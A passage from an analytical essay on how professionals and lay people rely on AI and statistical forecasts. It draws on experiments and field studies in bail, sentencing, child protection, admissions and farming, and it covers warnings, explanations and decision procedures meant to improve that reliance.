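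Cabitza and colleagues put appropriate reliance at only 28% overall, and at no more than 39% in any setting. Their measure is demanding, so these figures make the doctors' reliance look worse than it was. It counts a case where the doctor and the AI were both right from the start only if the doctor's confidence then rose, so a doctor who was already certain couldn't score for it. It counts a case where both stayed wrong only if the doctor's confidence fell. Suppose the claims reviewer became more confident in 15 of the 60 cases where both were right and less confident in 2 of the 10 where both were wrong. Her appropriate reliance would be 12 + 6 + 15 + 2, or 35%, although she was right 78% of the time.

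Across the settings, the doctors reading spinal X-rays switched most often, in 44% of disagreements, and improved most, by about 9 points, even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. The radiologists reading knee scans switched in only 13% and gained about 1 point. But only seven doctors took part in the spinal study and each read 12 images, so the difference may be due to chance.

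### Which error dominates

Other experiments have found strong over-reliance, including among professionals. In an early study of automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. All the students had instruments that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to report than students without it did. They also followed some of its wrong instructions even though their instruments showed the error.

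Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82% to 46%, when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists didn't record their own judgement before seeing the suggestion, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

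These results probably differ from Cabitza and colleagues' partly because of whether people made a judgement before seeing the advice. People tend to defend a diagnosis they have already committed to, but if they see an answer together with the question, they tend to start from that answer. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that asking for a first judgement may anchor the final one, and point out that many real decisions don't include this step. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement. Asking for one is the best way to measure reliance, but it may also make people look more stubborn than they would be at work.

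Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and co-authors, who found that people over-rely on highly capable AI and under-rely on weaker AI. So people notice which tools are better but overreact to the difference. For example, someone who finds that a tool is right nine times in ten may stop checking it and miss the one time it is wrong.

Experts who form their own view first are therefore more likely to under-rely on a tool, particularly if they have seen it make mistakes. Over-reliance is more likely when a usually reliable tool gives its advice first or the user is inexperienced. How often people reject wrong advice still varies widely between experiments. The people judging hotel reviews kept to their own judgement 72% of the time when the advice was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, participants overrode wrong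 advice in only about 40% of trials.

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, doubt that such experiments show how people behave at work. They share the concern that people accept AI advice without thinking it through, but they also criticise researchers for largely neglecting realistic decisions. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the smaller review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people, often crowd workers paid to do small online tasks, and seven used a simulated AI.

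It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Crowd workers have little reason to study the advice carefully, which could exaggerate over-reliance, but they also have no manager to ask why they rejected it, which could exaggerate under-reliance. In some experiments, advice is also wrong much more often than customers would tolerate. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study received wrong advice half the time, and earned 12 cents for each right answer. A ward nurse whose tool makes a serious error once a month gets far less practice at noticing errors, and is probably looking after several other patients when one occurs.

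## What users do with forecasts in courts, child protection, admissions and farming

Researchers can avoid the artificial conditions of many laboratory experiments by comparing what people do at work when they have a forecast and when they don't. Such studies are rare, partly because an organisation has to let somebody withhold the forecast from some cases. But they can measure results a buyer cares about, such as whether fewer children end up in hospital.

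### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the law set a default of immediate release without putting up money, though judges could decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%, whereas it would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the reform.

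Another measure, release without bail, changed more. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that it rose by 13 percentage points at first, according to The Intercept (2020), though more than half of that gain had gone by the start of 2016. The two measures differ because a defendant who can afford bail goes home whether or not the judge demands it. If a judge stops demanding bail from such defendants, more people are released without bail but the same people are in jail.

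The gap between 37 points and 4 is not clear evidence of severe under-reliance, because the default was a recommendation as well as a forecast. A judge might accept that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court and still think that too high for release. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges also had a self-interested reason to override the default. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge who frees someone who then commits a crime but hardly notice one who jails someone harmless. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges, the jail population fell sharply when the state introduced a risk score as part of a wider bail reform.

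Kentucky's judges also varied widely in how often they released low- and moderate-risk defendants without bail. Some released more than 70%, others almost none, and the median judge 37%. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of the reform. The study found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, a difference that a judge's general caution about risk can't explain.

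In Virginia, average results changed even less. The state's courts adopted a risk score in 2002 for people convicted of drug, fraud or theft offences whom the sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison. The legislature wanted to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk for a lighter punishment, such as probation. A score below a cut-off produced a recommendation for the lighter punishment, and the judge then decided. The share of eligible offenders who received it fell from 34% to 33%.

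However, judges had not ignored the score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders who just made the cut-off for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups had almost the same forecast risk, so a judge weighing the forecast itself would have treated them nearly alike. The difference was therefore mostly an effect of the recommendation.

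Sentences became shorter for low-risk offenders and longer for high-risk ones, so the average sentence did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this shift reduced reoffending, although locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have done so. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient to the young. Young people reoffend more, so they got higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 15 points relative to that of older offenders. The actual rise was 4 points. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

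The judges factored in the forecast in the full sense, because they combined the risk with a view about blame that the score leaves out. Whether they used the score well depends on whether that view is right, which data on reoffending can't settle. They were also more likely to be lenient to white offenders with high scores than to Black offenders with the same scores, which is harder to defend.

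The forecast was also less informative than its official status suggests. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. These predictions could sort many offenders into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

Virginia designed a separate risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, with no provision for shorter ones. Sentences nevertheless fell on average. One explanation is that a low score protected lenient judges, who could point to it if the offender committed another crime. A forecast can therefore change a user's decision by changing who will get the blame, even if it doesn't change what the user believes.

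### The bail trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The assessment uses age and criminal record to rate the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge may reject the recommendation.

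Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data on 1,891 cases. Because they could calculate the recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, they could measure agreement in both groups:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
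| Judge was stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points but did not reduce the judge's error rate. An error means either a signature release for a defendant who then misbehaves or a demand for cash bail from one who would have behaved.

The second kind of error is invisible in any single case, because of the missing-outcome problem, but random assignment allows researchers to measure the change in the total. Let *b* be the share of arrested people from whom the judge demands bail, *n* the share whom the judge releases on a signature and who then misbehave, and *q* the share who would misbehave if the judge released everyone that way. Of the people asked for bail, *q* − *n* would have misbehaved, so *b* − (*q* − *n*) would not. Adding the two kinds of error gives:

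error rate = *n* + *b* − (*q* − *n*) = 2*n* + *b* − *q*

Nobody knows *q*, but it is the same on average in two randomly formed groups, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Suppose that without the score a judge demands bail from 250 of 1,000 people, and 150 of those released misbehave. With the score, the figures are 260 and 145. Then 2*n* + *b* is 550 in both cases, so the number of errors is the same. With the score, the judge demands bail from ten more people, five of whom would have misbehaved and five of whom wouldn't have.

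If the court had always followed the recommendations, it would have done worse than the judge. It would have required cash bail in over a third of cases, whereas the judge required it in about a quarter, and many of the extra demands would have fallen on people who would have behaved without it. The difference in error rates was statistically clear for missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

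This result contrasts with the New York study, in which an algorithm chose better than judges. Dane County's tool was a simple fixed formula, while New York's was a model that researchers had built for the comparison. Grimon and Mills, who ran a child-protection trial in Colorado, also point out that Dane County's figures come from one judge. The figures also count both errors as equally bad. In an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and co-authors found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

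That analysis also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men it rated as risky. A second trial of the same tool, in Utah, may reveal more about why judges depart from it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial covering everything the judges could see, including the police's written reasons for each arrest.

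### Child protection in Colorado

The best evidence that professionals can use a forecast well comes from a child-protection agency in one of Colorado's largest counties. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator, and sends one for about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that gives these teams a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score forecasts whether the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 means a 48% chance.

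The agency trained its workers not to decide by the score alone and gave them examples of why. A child with no history at the agency would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history would get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect. The examples worked because the model's data came mainly from past records and included nothing about the new allegation. They showed workers what the score left out, unlike most suppliers' general warnings.

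For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see scores for only a randomly chosen group of families. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams were free to ignore the tool but consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the families with visible scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury, though that difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%. This result is statistically stronger, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance.

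When the teams could see the scores, they didn't investigate more families or more of the high-scoring children, but they chose different children among those with similar scores. Measuring only how often they agreed with the tool would have missed this change. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm when the teams had seen the scores.

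In the meeting notes, teams that saw the score mentioned siblings and custody more often, and more often distinguished new events from old ones. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving them from piecing together the family's history, which let them think about what the new allegation meant in light of it. This explanation is supported by the fact that nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the trial can't rule out that seeing any number at all reminded workers to consider the family's past. If so, a cheaper reminder might work as well.

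The law did not allow the agency to decide whom to investigate by score alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy. They took the families whose scores the teams hadn't seen and simulated investigating only the 30% of children with the highest scores. The outcome was known when the workers had made the same choice. For children outside the top 30% whom the workers had investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit. For children in the top 30% whom the workers had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

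Under these assumptions, workers with the tool did slightly better than the score alone for realistic benefits, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The summary's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is stronger than this result supports, although the true advantage could be larger because the assumptions favour the score.

The workers may have done better because the score forecasts how much danger a child is in, while the team has to decide whether another visit would help. The hospital had to make a similar decision about which patients a follow-up call would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. The workers also seem to have found most of the overlooked cases at the top of the scale. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams turned away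 came to nearly 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With it, the figure was about 0.1, so requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added little.

The trial also gives some evidence on whether such tools entrench prejudice. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk far more often than other children with similar risk. When teams had the score, the gap disappeared. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of the change is very uncertain. In the simulation, relying on the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. Grimon and Mills no longer find a statistically significant narrowing of gaps in children's health between social groups. They traced the highly significant result in earlier drafts to a software problem.

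The accuracy argument seems to hold in this agency. The forecast left out what a visit would achieve, but the workers knew about the allegation and used that knowledge to improve on their own earlier decisions and at least match the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that other designers should deliberately keep a tool's inputs narrow so that users have something to add. That doesn't follow from the trial, which didn't test a model that used the allegations as input. Such a model might make better forecasts, and children wouldn't benefit from a worse forecast just because it made the staff feel useful.

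### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues measured whether the content of a forecast matters. This is narrower than the effect of having the tool at all, which a trial can measure by showing the forecast to some users and hiding it from others. They worked with a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application in the 2021–22 cycle. The score forecast whether the university would admit the applicant, based on its past decisions. The university presented it as a rough signal of which applications might deserve early attention and never used it as a cut-off.

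Deliberately showing officers a bad score for a good applicant would be unfair. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues built two models of the same design, one from a single year of applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, by an average of two points in those cases. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

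Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers were following them. (In half of the detailed results by size of gap, the printed signs appear to be reversed, judging from the admission rates beside them, but correcting them leaves the pattern just as erratic.)

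Lee and colleagues say that the data rule out an effect larger than roughly one percentage point. These applicants had only about a 4% chance of admission, so a one-point increase would raise that chance by a quarter. The trial shows that the officers didn't follow the score mechanically, but the choice of model may still have harmed applicants.

It is also unclear whether the officers used the score well. They may have ignored it, or they may have considered it but sensibly not let a point or two decide a close case. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell from their design which happened. There is also no correct answer to compare the decisions with, because a university wants a varied class as well as strong students. The score predicted the choices the office usually made, so an officer who departed from it may have made a mistake or improved on those choices.

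### Monsoon forecasts and what farmers expected

A study can come closer to measuring whether people use a forecast appropriately if it records what they believed before they saw it. Burlig and co-authors did this in a randomised trial across 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, where some farmers received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. The date matters because farmers there must decide how much land to prepare, which crops to grow and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser before they know how long the growing season will be.

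The same forecast was good news for some farmers and bad news for others, depending on when they had expected the rains. Farmers who had expected the rains earlier than forecast planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who had expected them later spent more.

Suppose one farmer expects early rain and plans to plant five acres, while her neighbour expects late rain and plans to plant three. Both then receive a forecast of a date in between, so she cuts back to four and a half acres and he expands to three and a half. Both responded sensibly, but the average is still four acres, so researchers who looked only at the average would find no effect. They also couldn't measure whether the farmers followed the forecast, because a date doesn't specify how many acres to plant. If they recorded when each farmer expected rain before the forecast, they would know whether it should have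 led that farmer to plant more or less.

This standard rules out some kinds of poor use that a measure of agreement would miss. A farmer who ignores the forecast doesn't change their plans, and one who treats any official message as encouragement plants more whatever date the forecast gives. But in the courts, nobody recorded how risky each judge thought a defendant was before seeing the score, so a judge who agreed with it might have been persuaded by it or already held that view.

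The direction of the change doesn't show whether the farmers weighed the forecast against their own views or simply acted on it. Both would also have moved in the right directions if they had dropped their own views and planted exactly four acres because of the date. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether farmers with different soil or savings still made different choices after hearing the same date. They would also need each farmer's track record, and the forecaster's, to judge whether she moved far enough.

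### Customers of conflict and event forecasts

Nothing comparable exists for forecasts of war and unrest, though some users have described what they do. Corrado Scognamillo's team at the UN Development Programme trusts conflict models only where fighting has already begun. It finds three models useful, including CAST, from the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, and VIEWS, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

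The team's rule fits how such models work. The Economist quotes Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, as saying that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. CAST uses detailed records of violence to forecast attacks up to six months ahead. It correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings for July 2023 in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had already been fighting. Such models have little violence to extrapolate from in a peaceful province. Scognamillo says the available data also often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people perceive it.

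However, a model that performs badly on new conflicts may still do better than analysts working without it. Suppose violence breaks out in four of 200 peaceful provinces, and a model lists 20 provinces, including three of those four. It is wrong about 17 of the 20, so its users could easily call it unreliable. But if analysts working without it would have found only one of the four in a list of the same length, they should still consult it when deciding where to look more closely. Scognamillo's account doesn't include such a comparison. He also warns that forecasts may prompt crackdowns, which is a reason for care even when a model is accurate.

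No published study appears to have followed the customers of commercial AI forecasting firms such as Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen. Public information about how customers use the forecasts comes mostly from the firms. Toby Shevlane of Mantic told The Straits Times that some customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions. He did not say how often customers depart from a forecast, or whether they get better results when they do.

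A forecasting firm could find out by adapting the design of the monsoon trial. It could ask customers to write down their own probabilities and plans, then deliver the forecast immediately for a random half of the questions and withhold it for the rest until the customer had acted. Traders make enough decisions to produce results within months. A company that buys three forecasts a year about new regulations would have to pool its records with those of many other customers, and might not want to tell its supplier its plans.

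## Whether warnings and working procedures improve use, and who is responsible

The child-protection agency in Colorado and the American university both told their staff that a score should not decide a case. Neither can tell whether the instruction helped, because all staff received it. To find out, researchers have to warn some people and not others. A few have done so, mostly on tasks very different from forecasting. Courts had begun ordering warnings before these experiments appeared.

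### The cautions in the Loomis case

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included his three scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. All three were high. In the same report, the state's Department of Corrections cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

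The judge cited the scores anyway. The opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* quotes the judge as ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he couldn't check a score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, treated the calculation as a trade secret.

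In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

The court ordered that every report containing a COMPAS score list these limits in writing, along with five cautions. The cautions were that Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, keeps the weights secret; that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals; that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk; that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population; and that it was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

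The justices expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves, but a judge could hardly work that out from the list. It contains no error rate, and knowing that nobody has tested the tool in Wisconsin doesn't tell a judge whether scores there are too high or too low. The caution about groups, which resembles Allport's objection to statistics about delinquents, applies to every statistical forecast. The Department of Corrections was more concrete with its own staff, predicting that they would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account. An officer can at least learn from that figure that good reasons to depart from the score should be uncommon.

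The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the judge later said that without COMPAS it "would have been exactly the same". The court therefore approved the use of the tool in a case where, by its own account, the tool had made no difference. A judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to say the score didn't affect it, and may not be able to tell whether that is true.

One concurring justice tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply. When a high score leads a judge to choose prison in a close case, the judge has relied on it, yet there is little point in reading a score that can never change a decision.

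### What experiments on warnings have found

A general warning can make people less likely to follow bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each picture and was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. In an experiment with 198 people, about half first read that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. Those who read the warning misdiagnosed about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. Where the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well.

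The warning did no visible harm because the task was easy enough for people to judge most samples correctly without the AI. In a further experiment, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who had no AI. If a tool were more accurate than its users, unnecessary scepticism would lead them to make more mistakes.

The wording of a warning may matter too. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. On the misleading samples, the first group's error rate was 13%, the second's 20% and the third's 29%. The differences became less certain once the researchers allowed for two versions of the instructions (p = 0.068). The group with no figure followed the bad advice most, even though it later gave the most accurate estimate of how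 often the AI was wrong.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction closer to what suppliers write. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted geometric shapes or distinguished real photographs from generated ones, with advice from a mock AI that became much less accurate for a while. The researchers told about half the participants at the start to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice.

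Peters and Scharlau scored people on how well they told two categories apart, with 0 meaning guessing. The AI's advice raised scores by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other group. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5). Wrong advice lowered its scores by 0.64, compared with 0.68 in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Only one of the four experiments showed any benefit from the instruction.

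Repeating a warning beside every answer might work better than giving it once. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), about 400 people answered hard logic questions from an American law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common by design. For some people, each piece of advice came with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem.

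On the logic questions, the reminder widened the gap between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice (p = 0.04). It didn't clearly make their answers more accurate, and the researchers ran nine such comparisons on these questions without correcting for multiple comparisons. On the jars, people with the reminder moved their answers less towards the advice but were no better at choosing when to move them.

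*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for practical tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A warning may even raise trust. In the exploratory study *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits.

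This is thin evidence for such a common practice. The experiments with tissue samples, shapes and logic questions didn't involve forecasts of future events, and none followed anyone for more than about ten days. They don't show how a warning affects a sales planner who has seen it every week for a year.

The insurance reviewer who disagreed with her tool on 30 claims shows why a general warning can do harm. She switched to the tool's answer 12 times when it was right and 4 times when it was wrong, and finished with 78 correct answers out of 100. Suppose a warning makes her switch half as often, whether the tool is right or wrong. She loses six good switches and avoids two bad ones, so her score falls to 74. If she had been right in 20 of the disagreements and the tool in 10, the same warning would have raised her score from 78 to 79.

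Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The Colorado agency similarly trained its workers on what the score left out, although the trial didn't test that training separately. A flood service could also list what its model leaves out, but it would have to find out where the model fails and keep the list up to date.

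### Thinking before seeing the forecast

A company can also have the coat buyer record her estimate before she opens the software's forecast. The forecast then can't influence her estimate, and the company has a record of both. But recording an estimate for every product takes time, and people tend to defend an answer once they have given it.

In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad slightly, but they mostly kept their own answers either way. A recorded estimate may therefore be more useful to a company that combines it with the forecast by a rule than to one that leaves the buyer to reconcile the two.

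Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people stop and think, which they call *cognitive forcing*. In their experiment, 199 people made decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who were shown a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If a firm lets its staff choose their own software, they might choose a version without these steps.

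Bo and colleagues tried a related method, removing the conclusion from the AI's advice but leaving the reasoning, so people had to work out the answer themselves. On both tasks, people were better at keeping their own answer when the advice was bad. On the jar task, they also made less use of good advice, perhaps because some didn't bother to finish the sum, and they took considerably longer. Extra effort can also put people off looking at the advice at all, as it did the students who never typed in the code to see their assistant's forecast.

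### Explanations, stated uncertainty and feedback

Suppliers often explain their forecasts, hoping users will spot faulty reasoning, but the results have been disappointing. Berger and colleagues compared 16 versions of explained advice with plain advice and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer did no better with explanations than without them.

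According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone can make people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Opening a forecast's two or three most important sources takes a few minutes and can expose a false fact, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from true facts.

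Stated uncertainty is meant to show users which outputs to doubt. Bo and colleagues highlighted the words in GPT-4o's advice that the model had been least sure of. People resisted bad advice more often on the logic questions, but became more reluctant to adopt good advice in full on the jars. The highlighting did not clearly improve their choice of when to follow the advice on either task. One likely reason is that a model's certainty about each word does not reliably indicate whether its answer is right.

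Feedback on outcomes gives users a chance to learn when a tool is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and co-authors had pooled. In those studies, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies had told participants the right answer after each case, and a typical study gave people 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

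In the studies without feedback, people with AI did about 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. In those with feedback, they did about 0.12 better, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers:

| AI advice with explanations | Compared with the better of the two alone | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | 0.31 standard deviations worse | 0.48 worse to 0.11 worse |
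| Feedback on outcomes | 0.30 standard deviations better | 0.18 worse to 0.48 better |

Plausibly, people can use an explanation only once they have learned which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But none of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

Forecasting is also hard to learn from feedback. If the café owner receives ten 20% flood forecasts a year and the service is well calibrated, she should expect two floods. But if the true chance were 40% each time, she would still see two or fewer about one year in six. Courts also face the missing-outcome problem. Feedback is likely to work best for decisions like the bakery's, which produce a clear result every night, but even then a company has to pay someone to record the results and show them to the staff.

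### Limited room to adjust

Some people reject a good forecast because they dislike having no say in it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let participants choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model for a forecasting task. Participants were considerably more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only by a small amount, and they forecast better as a result. Allowing small adjustments can therefore reduce algorithm aversion while limiting the damage from bad adjustments.

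A limit on adjustments does harm when the user knows something important. Suppose a shop lets its buyer change the software's forecast of 300 coats by up to 10%. She can raise it to 320 on a hunch, but she can't raise it to 450 when the rival shop across the road closes down. In the British sales planners' records, large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones, which suggests that this drawback is serious. A strict limit would have blocked many of the best-informed changes while allowing the small ones. Some restraint would have helped, though, because the planners also tended to overshoot. A shop could allow a larger change when the buyer names a fact that a colleague can check, such as the rival shop's closing.

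### Combining judgements by rule

Another approach is to stop asking people to weigh advice. In Berger and colleagues' *hybrid confirmation tree*, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI.

Let *u* be the chance that each person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right, and suppose their errors are independent. The procedure reaches the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when they disagree and the second person is right:

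accuracy = *ua* + *u*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *u*)*au*

If a second person decides the cases where the first person and the AI disagree, the final answer can be more accurate than either a person or the AI alone. When each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 83% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168). The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so 100 cases need 138 human judgements.

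Real errors aren't independent, because people and AI often find the same cases hard. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in disagreements that made up about 21% of all cases and wrong in disagreements that made up about 13%. On those averages, 100 cases would go roughly as follows:

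| Who settles a disagreement | First person's mistakes corrected | First person's right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7 | 3 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 15 | 7 |
| The AI | 21 | 13 |

The second person therefore improves on ordinary advice, but on these rounded averages the net gain of eight answers is no larger than the gain from always accepting the AI's answer. The procedure also ensures that at least one person has independently reached each final decision, which may matter to an organisation that has to defend that decision.

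Accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people by how well they did without AI. When a high performer broke ties for low performers, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than when low performers had AI advice. When another low performer broke the ties, accuracy was about one point lower than with AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every scan and ask a senior doctor only about disagreements. These results come from recombining answers people had already given in earlier experiments, so they don't show how the procedure would work on a busy ward.

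A company can also let the tool settle the cases in which its confidence score is high and send only the rest to people. Suppose an insurer's tool is 98% accurate on 320 of the day's 400 claims and 60% accurate on the other 80. If the reviewer takes only the 80, she has six minutes for each, instead of the 72 seconds she would have if she reviewed all 400. If the extra time lets her get 75% of the 80 right, the insurer gains 12 correct answers a day over using the tool alone.

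Nobody then looks at the other 320 claims, about six of which the tool gets wrong. A new fault that made the tool confidently wrong could also go unnoticed, so the reviewer should still check a random sample. The arrangement works only if the tool's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which the insurer would have to test first. The confirmation tree uses disagreement to pick out hard cases instead, but it needs a person to judge every case once.

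### The case for an accountable person

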